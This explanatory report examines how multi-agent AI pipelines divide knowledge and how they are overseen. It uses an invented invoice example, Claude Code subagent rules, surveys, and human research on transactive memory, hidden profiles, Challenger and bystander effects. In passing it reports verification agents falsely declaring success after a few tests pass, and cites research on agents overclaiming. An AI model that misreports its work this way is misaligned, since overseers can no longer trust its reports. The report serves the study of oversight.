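# Oversight of multi-agent AI pipelines in which no single agent holds the full picture

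## How agent pipelines divide work, knowledge and oversight

A multi-agent pipeline is software in which several AI agents each do part of a job and pass their results to one another. Companies use such pipelines mostly to write and test code, and sometimes to answer customers or process documents. The agents often run on the same language model and differ only in the instructions, tools and documents that their builders give them. When a job is divided this way, every agent can do its own part acceptably and the result can still be wrong or unsafe, because the fault lies in how the parts fit together. Overseeing a pipeline means arranging for somebody or something to catch such faults. They can arise even when all the agents cooperate, work for one operator and share a goal. Agents that collude or sabotage one another are a separate subject.

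### Agents, contexts and handoffs

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools (opening a file, running a program, sending a payment) and observes what happened, then repeats the steps. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

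An agent works from its context, which is all the text available to it: its instructions, the messages it has received, the documents it has opened and the results of its own actions. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing outside the context affects what the agent does next. A fact in the company's files or in another agent's context makes no difference unless it is also in the agent's own context. Saying that an agent "sees" or "knows" something means that the text is in its context.

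In a role-specialised pipeline, each agent does a different part of the job and has its own context. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the job into subtasks and assigns them to the others, which many products call subagents or workers. A handoff occurs whenever a task, message or file passes from one agent to another.

Builders keep agents' contexts separate partly because each context holds a limited number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read. In the research system that the AI company Anthropic built, as Simon Willison described it in 2025, each subtask had its own context, so the system could get through far more text than the 200,000 tokens that fit into one. The lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory because the system cut off anything past that limit. *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic's guide for developers, adds that agents can work in parallel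 and that an agent with a few relevant tools chooses among them better than one with forty. It also reports that pipelines typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent work, and that each handoff loses context. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

### One request, step by step

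The information that agents hand to each other depends on the product. Anthropic documents the exact rules for Claude Code, its coding tool. A new subagent starts without the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator passes it only the prompt it writes for the task, and gets back only the subagent's final message. The following invented request is handled under those rules at a building firm that has given its agents access to its payment system.

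1. A manager asks the orchestrator to pay this month's invoices from the firm's two sites, and adds that payments to any one supplier above 10,000 in total need the finance director's sign-off. The orchestrator's context holds the whole request. It does not hold the invoices, which are in two folders that the orchestrator has not opened.
2. The orchestrator writes a prompt for each of two payment agents, one per folder, and copies the sign-off rule into both word for word. Neither prompt mentions the other folder.
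3. The north agent opens its folder and finds, among forty invoices, one for 9,000 from a scaffolding company. Its total for that supplier is 9,000, which is under the limit, so it pays. The south agent finds a different invoice from the same scaffolding company, also for 9,000, and pays it for the same reason.
4. Each agent sends back a final message: all invoices paid, no supplier over 10,000. The names and amounts stay behind in the two agents' contexts.
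5. The orchestrator combines the messages and tells the manager that it has paid everything and no supplier went over 10,000.

The scaffolding company was paid 18,000 without anyone's approval. Each payment agent's message was accurate about its own folder, but the orchestrator drew a false conclusion by combining two true statements.

Every part of this chain is ordinary. In a worked example from Anthropic's guide, a customer-support agent needs an order's status, so a lookup agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 that the support agent needs. The design is meant to discard the rest, which is at least 95% of the text. This works when the builder knows beforehand which details will matter. In the invoice case, the supplier's name mattered only in combination with something in the other folder.

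Claude Code can also give a subagent more context by forking, which starts it with a copy of the conversation so far. A forked payment agent would know that there were two folders, but not what the other agent was finding in the second one. The tool can also let subagents message each other by name, so one could ask another for the missing fact if it had a reason to.

### Distributed knowledge

The firm's agents had what logicians call distributed knowledge of the breach. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact when the fact follows from the members' pooled information, even if no member knows it. The north agent knew that its own payment, *x*, was 9,000, but it knew nothing about the south agent's payment, *y*. The rule requires sign-off when *x* + *y* is more than 10,000, so the north agent needed to know whether *y* was more than 1,000, and its context didn't show this. The south agent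 knew *y* but not *x*, so it couldn't tell whether sign-off was required either. Anyone with both contexts could find the breach by adding the two payments.

Stricter local checks only partly solve the problem. If the firm lowered each agent's limit to 5,000, two agents could never exceed 10,000 between them, but the pipeline would hold up a single payment of 9,000, which the rule allows. With ten agents, the safe limit would fall to 1,000 each. Checking one payment at a time will either stop some permissible payments or let some breaches through, and avoiding both requires combining the amounts somewhere. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that failures of this sort cannot be broken down into failures by individual agents, and they conclude that governance has to target the whole system.

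Human groups have the same problem, and psychologists have studied it since the 1980s. They use hidden profiles, which are decision tasks in which members can find the right answer only by pooling what each of them privately knows. They also use the idea of a transactive memory system, which is a group's division of knowledge together with its shared sense of who knows what.

### Information, responsibility and authority

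In the example the missing thing was information. It is easy to change the story so that something else is missing.

Suppose the payment agents had listed every payment in their final messages. Both sums of 9,000 would then be in the orchestrator's context, and it could add them up. It might well not do so. Its task at that stage is to collect two reports, and each payment agent's task ends at the edge of its folder, so the total is nobody's job. What is missing now is responsibility. (A related tendency in people, to act less on a problem when others could also act, goes by the name diffusion of responsibility.)

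Or suppose that a third agent reviews all payments before they go out and spots the breach, but cannot hold a payment. The gap is then one of authority. Developers can easily create this gap by accident, or for good reasons. A developer using Claude Code can give a subagent a short list of tools, and according to Anthropic's documentation, any tool not on the list is absent from that subagent's session, with no permission prompt and no error. A reviewer that can only read files is safer in one respect, since it cannot damage anything, but this also prevents it from fixing the problems it finds. It can only report them in its final message, which the orchestrator may then summarise.

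Fixing one of these gaps can leave the other two in place. For example, longer reports between agents give them more information but don't give any of them the power to stop a payment, and that power is of little use to an agent that never sees the second invoice.

### What oversight involves, and who does it

An overseer must see what the agents are doing, judge it against the request and the rules, and be able to intervene by stopping the run, changing the result or passing the matter to someone who can. Companies can often see what their agents are doing but can't intervene. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported a survey from the trade publication VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises could not halt runaway agent spending in real time.

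The overseer may be another agent. Anthropic's guide recommends a verification subagent whose only job is to test the main agent's work, and says the subagent's most significant failure is declaring success after one or two tests pass. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises asking for a reviewer that has not seen the earlier discussion when an unbiased opinion matters. However, such a reviewer can miss faults that are only apparent to someone who knows what was said in that discussion.

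Ordinary software can also do it. Claude Code lets a developer cap how deeply subagents nest, how many run at once and how much a run may spend. It enforces those caps whatever the model decides, whereas a written instruction only influences the model. For the building firm, a payment ledger that totals each supplier's payments before releasing money would have held back the second 9,000. But somebody would have had to think of that rule in advance and express it in a form a program can apply.

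People still do most of the checking in the systems for which there is evidence. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 74% relied on human evaluation, and 68% said that their agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 56% of the organisations surveyed in August 2026 let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

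A person at the end of a pipeline has a worse version of the orchestrator's problem. The building firm's manager was in some sense overseeing the work, but received only one reassuring sentence about it.

### Pipelines in use in 2026

Reid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found that organisations have plenty of agents but rarely connect them on purpose. This is an informed impression from consultations with people from marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, ten of whom they thank by name. Where firms do chain agents together, as in customer service, a router agent usually sends the query to one specialist with the original context in full, so the losses in the invoice example are unlikely. They single out coding as the exception, where commercial tools start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

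The interviews by Pan and colleagues fit that picture, though they date from April to November 2025 and the researchers warn against reading them as estimates of prevalence. In 16 of the 20 cases, the builders had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent makes its own choices only within each step. A second model scores the answers and sends human experts those with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. A mistake is confirmed much later, when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

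The closest thing to a count of multi-agent use is Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. It found 59% using agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. Asked about their current set-up, 69% reported a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% several overlapping or coordinated ones. Daily use was more common among people with several agents, at 85% of the specialised group and 77% of the coordinated group, against 54% of those with one. Multi-agent set-ups therefore probably account for a larger share of agent work than of users. The vendor Databricks' *State of AI Agents 2026* (2026) reports that use of multi-agent systems grew 327% in four months. It doesn't give their share of all use, and rapid growth from a very small base would be consistent with the survey results.

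Coding tools may be changing this without anyone deciding to build a pipeline. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 90% used coding agents at least weekly and 39% used Claude Code at work, up from 18% in January. Claude Code can start subagents by itself, those subagents can start more, and a separate feature coordinates dozens to hundreds of agents in one run. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five that can delegate to subagents, in quite different ways. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, the model decides when to start a subagent and what to tell it.

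How often the tools delegate to subagents depends heavily on the model. On questions about large codebases, *SWE Atlas* (2026) recorded at least one subagent in 96% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and in about 1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an equivalent tool available. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents ordinary work requests that didn't mention delegation. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, the open-weight GLM-5.3 in 74, and Claude Opus 5 in none. The Opus 5 result is surprising because Anthropic describes the model as readier to delegate than earlier ones. The reason may be that Claude Code adds a line to its standard instructions for Opus 5 against starting subagents unless asked.

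Agents that start subagents do not always divide the main work among them. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Codex could delegate while building software from scratch. It started between 4 and 20 subagents per run, but in 29 of 30 runs none of them wrote any code. Over 354 benchmark runs per tool, *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that Codex delegated early, with little overlap between its subagents. Claude Code started later and, in the median run that used subagents, had several working at once for more than half of the run. These figures all come from test runs, and nobody has published comparable ones for everyday use. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy. It reports that agents cooperate well when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input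 and output, but have trouble dealing with each other as lasting peers.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

With deployment this young, evidence about oversight comes from four places, and none of them is a large record of pipelines in ordinary use.

The oldest research relevant to agent pipelines is on human groups, and it has the best-tested explanations. It can suggest where a team of agents will go wrong but cannot confirm it, because agents have no reputation to protect and several may be copies of one model with the same blind spots.

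Controlled experiments on agents can isolate a cause by giving the same model the same job alone and in a team, or by changing one instruction and keeping the rest the same. However, the tasks are usually artificial, and the size of an effect is specific to the models and set-up tested, which may be out of date within months.

Studies of traces, the recorded messages and actions of a run, follow an error from the agent that introduced it to the final result. They depend on someone correctly labelling where the run went wrong, and they seldom show whether a different arrangement would have caught the error. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes a similar weakness in its delegation figures. The agents chose when to delegate, and chose differently in different scenarios, so comparing runs with and without subagents does not isolate the effect of delegation.

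Case reports show that a failure can happen outside a test, often with details that no experimenter would have invented. They come from organisations willing to publish, usually after something went wrong, and they don't include how many similar runs went well.

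## Human research on who knows what in a group

People in a group rarely know everything the group knows, but they usually manage because they know whom to ask. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues described this arrangement in 1985 and called it transactive memory. Two other lines of research explain why groups often fail to draw on knowledge that most of their members lack. Psychologists have run experiments in which people discuss a decision without mentioning the facts that would settle it, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

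### Memory held through other people

Wegner's theory began with couples. One partner may not know where the candles are, but can find them in a blackout by asking the other. The theory gives each piece of knowledge a content, a label (the subject it belongs to) and a location (the person who holds it). Someone who knows only the label and location can still get the content by asking. Each member therefore needs to remember only one area in detail, and roughly who covers the rest.

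Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, named three processes that a transactive memory system depends on. Directory updating means learning who knows what. Information allocation means passing a new item to the member who covers its subject. Retrieval coordination means using the directory to plan how to find an item.

According to *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner et al., 1991), strangers start with a crude idea of who knows what, guessing at each other's knowledge from sex and age. Partners improve on these guesses by making agreements (whoever agrees to do the bills becomes the source on money), comparing how much each of them knows, and noticing who encountered something first, for longest or most recently.

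To test whether couples have such a system, the three researchers recruited 59 dating couples and asked pairs to memorise 64 items from seven subjects, such as food, history and television. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger. In half of the pairs, the experimenter told each person which subjects to remember. Couples recalled more items than strangers when no subjects were assigned (31.4 against 27.6), but fewer when subjects were assigned (23.8 against 30.1). The researchers concluded that the imposed plan had interfered with a division of labour that the couples already had.

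The reversal is the stronger result, since the couples' advantage without assignments only just reached statistical significance. Partners also studied in silence and wrote down their answers separately, so the experiment did not test the half of the theory about retrieving information by asking a partner. The differences were in what each individual remembered, with no sign that the pair added anything beyond that. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review of later work, lists measuring genuine group-level memory as one of two main problems with Wegner's theory.

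Researchers often shorten the idea to "who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, object that this leaves out too much, because members must also know different things and have habits of storing, passing on and asking for knowledge. Those habits can produce what Wegner called integrations, in which members link separate pieces of knowledge and learn something none of them knew. The building firm's agents had distributed knowledge of the breach, but they needed an integration for any one of them to know about it.

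In most workplaces nobody can observe these processes directly, so researchers use a questionnaire. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, developed a 15-item scale and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 teams of business students doing consulting work and 27 teams from technology companies. It measures three things:

- specialisation, or how far members hold different knowledge
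- credibility, or how far they rely on what the others know
- coordination, or how smoothly they combine it.

Lewis and Herndon warn that these are indirect signs of a transactive memory system, and that none means much on its own. For example, a team can score high on coordination because its task is easy.

### Training people together or apart

*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) extended the theory from couples to work groups. Participants learned to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and assemble a radio in a group of three. People who had trained in a group stayed in it, while the others joined newly formed groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

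Groups that trained together might have done better simply because their members knew and liked each other. To check this, the researchers rated videotapes of the groups for several social and cognitive factors, and found that joint training helped mainly through transactive memory. Lewis later turned the signs of transactive memory they looked for into a questionnaire.

A follow-up by Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000), *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, is more useful for designing a pipeline. It added groups whose members had trained alone but then received a written sheet about each other's skills. These groups did about as well as the groups that had trained together, apparently because members could also learn who knew what from the sheet.

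In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies and found a strong positive relationship between team cognition and performance, even after accounting for teams' behaviour and motivation. Team cognition includes transactive memory and shared mental models, the understanding that members have in common. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023) summarises earlier meta-analyses as showing that transactive memory predicts performance better than shared mental models do, so dividing knowledge in a complementary way seems to help a team more than having everyone think alike.

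Bachrach, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Transactive memory systems in context*, analysed 76 studies and found that the link between transactive memory (a group's shared knowledge of who knows what) and team performance varied in strength with national culture. Transactive memory was also weaker in teams whose members had more varied information and backgrounds, even though those teams have the most to gain from it.

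Most of this evidence is correlational, and a team may come to trust its members' knowledge because it is doing well. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also expected higher correlations when people rated a team's performance than when researchers measured it, partly because raters may give a team credit for looking like it works well together. The claim that transactive memory causes better work therefore depends heavily on laboratory experiments like the one with the radios.

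### How the directory fails

A group's directory of who knows what can be wrong, members can have different versions of it, or they can ignore it. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, call the corresponding qualities accuracy, sharedness and validation. A group can do well on one and badly on another. If everyone sends their tax questions to the same colleague, who knows little about tax, the directory is shared but inaccurate, and the group gets wrong answers.

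The cues people use to judge who knows what can easily lead to this kind of misplaced trust. Lewis and Herndon cite an experiment in which people used gender stereotypes to infer what their partner knew, then divided the work accordingly. Similarly, the last person to speak to the client may not have understood them. Lewis's scale offers little protection because it measures whether members say they rely on each other, not whether that reliance is justified.

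Directories also go out of date. In *Hivemind*, a proposal for letting office workers' AI assistants share knowledge, Sundaresan (2026) argues that people stop maintaining directories when they get busy, and that this is the main reason transactive memory has not spread beyond small, stable teams. This is Sundaresan's interpretation of earlier work, and the paper does not test it.

In a 2007 laboratory study that Lewis and Herndon describe, groups learned an assembly task and then had one member replaced. They tended to keep the old division of knowledge, which hurt their performance. This was due more to how they passed on and retrieved knowledge than to gaps in what they knew. Groups that the experimenters coached to pause and reflect on who now knew what avoided the problem, and did better than groups that had kept all their members.

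When a member leaves, the group also loses the knowledge that only they had. In the couples experiment, each pair recalled about 28 items between them, but both people remembered only about 5 of them. Specialisation makes a group efficient by removing duplicate knowledge, which would otherwise serve as a backup.

In the last failure, neither partner stores an item because each assumes the other will have it. Wegner and colleagues, who describe these lapses, expected them when responsibilities are reshuffled, such as when a partner who never handled directions starts to. But something similar can happen with no change in the group and no bad expert, whenever an item belongs to neither partner's subject. The total paid to the scaffolding company belonged to neither folder, so a directory listing a north agent and a south agent would have had no entry for it.

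### Discussions that stay on common ground

A group may fail to pool what its members know, even when it has the right people and an hour to talk. Psychologists demonstrate this with tasks called hidden profiles, in which the facts that everybody has point to the wrong answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives an example in which four people choose where to send evacuees. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-stocked hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has stopped the truck. None of these four facts looks decisive alone, but together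 they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill and its driveway.

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was the best choice given all the facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers split up the facts in that candidate's favour, so that each member saw only some of them, 18% did. These groups could have pieced together all the facts by talking, but they mostly settled on whichever candidate had the most support at the start.

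In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned common information more than unique information by two standard deviations, a very large difference for social psychology. A group with a hidden profile was eight times less likely to find the solution than a group with full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unique information made better decisions. Whether groups talked by computer or face to face made no difference.

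Discussion sometimes helps more. Li and colleagues ran three such tasks with people before turning to language models. Participants chose the correct answer 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap. Part of the difficulty lay in the reasoning, since about four in ten people with complete information still answered incorrectly.

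#### Why unique facts stay out of the discussion

Groups mention shared facts more often partly because more people can bring them up. If each person who knows a fact has an independent chance *p* of mentioning it, and *k* people know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 30%, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to every member comes up 76% of the time in a group of four and 88% in a group of six. The model predicts this gap without assuming that anyone is biased or withholding information. *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups* (Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, 1989) found the predicted pattern. Discussions covered 46% of shared facts and 18% of unshared ones, and the gap was wider in the larger groups.

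The arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because people also resist unique facts once they hear them. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested individuals without a group. They let each person form an opinion from partial facts and then provided the rest. Many kept their first opinion because they judged the facts that supported it to be better and more important. A further explanation is that members learn to repeat what everyone already knows, because facts that others can confirm sound more credible and people who mention them seem more competent.

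#### What helps

One remedy is to tell people who knows what, which connects this research to Wegner's. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone was told who was the expert on which suspect, but not when each member was only told privately about their own expertise, which suggests that it helps when colleagues know whom to ask.

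*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) found that groups also did better when members initially favoured different options, even if nobody favoured the right one. Structuring the discussion is less reliable. In the 1989 experiment, it led the six-person groups to discuss more facts, but everybody already knew most of the additional ones.

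These tasks exaggerate the everyday problem. Experimenters arrange the facts so that the information everyone shares is misleading, but outside the laboratory it is often right. Critics add that real colleagues may withhold information for their own reasons, which the experiments don't test. This second criticism hardly applies to a pipeline whose agents share a goal.

### Challenger and structural secrecy

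The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this in a teleconference. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation over their engineers' objections, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute.

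The evidence against launching Challenger was stronger than the engineers' charts suggested. The charts concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which hid the link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident plotted damage against temperature for all 24 earlier flights. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, calculated from the earlier flights that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at the launch temperature was at least 13%.

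In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had come to see O-ring damage as normal because, over several years, they had met each new instance with an analysis showing that it was tolerable. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She argued that the rest of the organisation failed to correct them because of structural secrecy, her term for the way an organisation's ordinary structure and procedures keep people from knowing what others in it know, even if nobody conceals anything.

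Structural secrecy has two main sources in her account. The first is division of labour, which puts knowledge in separate units. Outsiders who receive a specialist document often can't judge it, so they rely on the specialists' own conclusion. The second is reporting, which leaves out detail as information moves up. Before each flight, the boosters went through a four-level review. Engineers presented long technical analyses at the bottom, and each level passed a more condensed version to the next. A problem that the level below had declared an acceptable risk reached the top as a brief item or not at all. The people with the most authority therefore saw the least evidence, and others had already interpreted it. NASA's safety staff were in no better position, because they got their information from the engineers they were checking.

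The presidential commission had judged Marshall's managers more harshly, criticising their tendency to contain serious problems and solve them internally instead of passing them up. Vaughan replied that the managers had followed the reporting rules, which did not require them to pass on a concern the contractor had withdrawn. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected for a different reason in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. In his view, the engineers did speak up and their superiors overruled them under pressure to launch, so an explanation based on culture distracts from the use of power.

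Perrow's argument is more convincing on the teleconference itself. Everyone with a say in Thiokol's reversal had heard the engineers' objections, so missing information cannot explain it. Structural secrecy better explains why years of O-ring damage caused so little alarm higher up. Neither account fits the missing temperature chart well, because NASA and Thiokol had the flight records but nobody put them together in time. The disaster thus involved gaps in information, responsibility and authority, and fixing any one of them might have stopped the launch.

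The official investigation into the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia found many of the same organisational faults. Vaughan worked on the investigation's report, so it supports her account less strongly than an independent report would.

### Limits of the comparison with software agents

Wegner and colleagues argued that human groups need transactive memory because people's brains are not connected, unlike computers that read from and write to the same store. Agents fall somewhere in between. A developer can copy one agent's whole context into another in a moment, and could give a reviewer the complete trace of a run. No NASA official could have had such a record of the engineers' thinking. But developers often divide the knowledge among agents anyway, and an agent or reviewer with the full context can still miss things. People in the hidden-profile experiments often made the wrong choice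 even when they had all the facts.

Agents also start a job without a shared history. The couples in Wegner's experiment had known each other for more than two years on average, while a new subagent may have only its prompt. A pipeline is therefore more like a group of strangers, whom assigned subjects neither harmed nor clearly helped. The written skill sheets are a more encouraging precedent. Software could produce such a sheet for every run from the agents' instructions and tools, which would remove much of the upkeep that people neglect. The sheet would still omit whatever an agent learned after the run began.

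The biggest difference from human groups is that several agents may be copies of one model, even if their instructions differ. Agreement between two copies is weaker evidence that a conclusion is right than agreement between two engineers with different training, because whatever misled one copy may well have misled the other. The benefit of initial disagreement may be harder to get for the same reason.

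Some of the human explanations should apply to agents better than others. Perrow's explanation of the reversal has no obvious counterpart among agents, and neither does the wish to seem competent, although a model trained on human writing could imitate the behaviour. Other explanations require no motive, including the arithmetic of who mentions what, opinions formed from misleading shared facts, and summaries that omit an important detail. Researchers have since tested language models on hidden profiles. Developers can at least change the arithmetic in a way that a chairperson cannot, by requiring every agent to list the facts that only it has seen. This raises *p* for those facts towards 1, provided that the agent can tell which ones they are.

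## Human research on diffusion of responsibility

A group can have all the information it needs and still do nothing, because each member leaves the problem to someone else. Psychologists began to study this after the New York Times reported in 1964 that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping or calling the police. Later researchers found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but by then the story had prompted decades of experiments.

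### The seizure experiment

In the best known of these experiments, Darley and Latané put 72 New York University students in separate rooms to talk about college life over an intercom (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Each student thought one, two or five other people were in the discussion, but the other voices were all recordings. One was of a man who said he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help, and after about two minutes his line went dead. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could hear the victim but couldn't find out what anyone else was doing.

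Of the students who thought that only they could hear the seizure, 85% left their room to report it before the line went dead. The figure was 62% among those who thought one other person could hear it, and 31% among those who thought four others could. Within six minutes, all the students who thought they were the only listener had reported it, but only 62% of those who thought there were four others had. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

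The students who stayed in their rooms still cared what happened to the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They said the other bystanders had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. Scores on personality scales, including one for social responsibility, did not predict who would help.

Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why people might respond more slowly when others are present: the duty to act falls on nobody in particular, any blame for not acting will be shared, and somebody else may already be getting help. The experiment can't separate these reasons. Only the third is a guess about the facts, and it is sometimes reasonable. An AI agent that assumes a later reviewer will catch a fault is making a similar guess, which doesn't require a sense of duty or a fear of blame.

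In one variation, the other bystander claimed to be a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five students who heard this still reported the seizure, and as fast as anyone else. Five people are too few to settle much, but nothing suggests that they left the emergency to the person who seemed best qualified, as members of a good transactive memory system would.

### Other reasons for doing nothing

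Latané and Darley later described helping as a sequence of steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency and decide that it is their responsibility to act. Diffusion of responsibility affects the last step. Other people can also interfere with the second step, because their calm faces are evidence that nothing is wrong.

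In another 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley showed that people are less likely to report a possible emergency when others ignore it. Smoke seeped into a waiting room, and three-quarters of the people who were alone reported it. Only one in ten did when two other people in the room had been told to ignore the smoke. Others' reactions can't explain the results of the seizure experiment, because participants couldn't see or hear how the others were reacting.

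It deals less completely with the fear of being judged. The students worried about looking foolish by overreacting, and about spoiling the experiment. But those who thought they were the only bystander faced the same experimenter, and most of them went for help quickly.

Diffusion of responsibility and misplaced trust in others' approval can call for different remedies. An agent that has taken two colleagues' approval as proof that a result is fine may need to see the original evidence, and telling it that it is responsible for the result may not help. Researchers have since measured diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents, where it must also be separated from misplaced trust.

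### One person's chance of helping and the group's

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced individual helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect that was weaker in dangerous situations. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with another bystander. When he was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with another bystander went to help. People may have less doubt about whether to act when an emergency is obvious.

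These figures all give one person's chance of helping, but a victim needs only one person to help. If bystanders act independently, the chance that at least one helps can be calculated in the same way as the chance that someone in a discussion mentions a fact. For the seizure results, it is 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the victim's chances would have been almost the same in all three cases by the time the line went dead. People in the larger group were slower to act, however. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had acted, but none of those who believed four others were listening had.

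Whether a larger group is safer depends on how much each person holds back. A lone bystander failed to act 15% of the time. Five bystanders are safer than one if each fails to act less than 68% of the time (0.15^(1/5)), so each must help at least 32% of the time. The students helped 31% of the time, almost exactly the break-even point, so the group would have been safer had they been slightly less reluctant.

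Outside the laboratory, victims seem more likely to get help when more bystanders are present. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, although on average only about four of the 16 bystanders present did so. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

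The recordings don't refute the bystander effect, because they can't show what each person would have done alone. The researchers also counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including their friends, who have more reason to intervene than strangers. The benefit of having more people present depends on how many of them can see the problem. Everyone on a street can see a fight, but often only one or two agents in a pipeline have a particular fault in their contexts.

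### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models the bystander's situation as a game in which each of *n* players decides, at the same time and without talking, whether to act. If anyone acts, every player receives a benefit *b*, and each player who acts loses a smaller amount, *c*. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything. Each player would prefer that someone else act, but would rather act than have nobody do so.

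The ideal result is for exactly one player to act, but players who can't communicate have no way to agree on which one. The usual solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which everyone acts with the same probability *p* and nobody can gain by changing it. This requires acting and waiting to pay equally well. Acting pays *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting pays *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 players acts, so

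*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)].

This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. Each player therefore fails to act with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and the chance that all *n* of them fail is

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose that acting costs a tenth of the benefit. With two players, each acts 90% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that nobody acts. With nine, each acts only 25% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 7.5%. Adding more players raises that chance towards 10%, the ratio of cost to benefit, but never above it.

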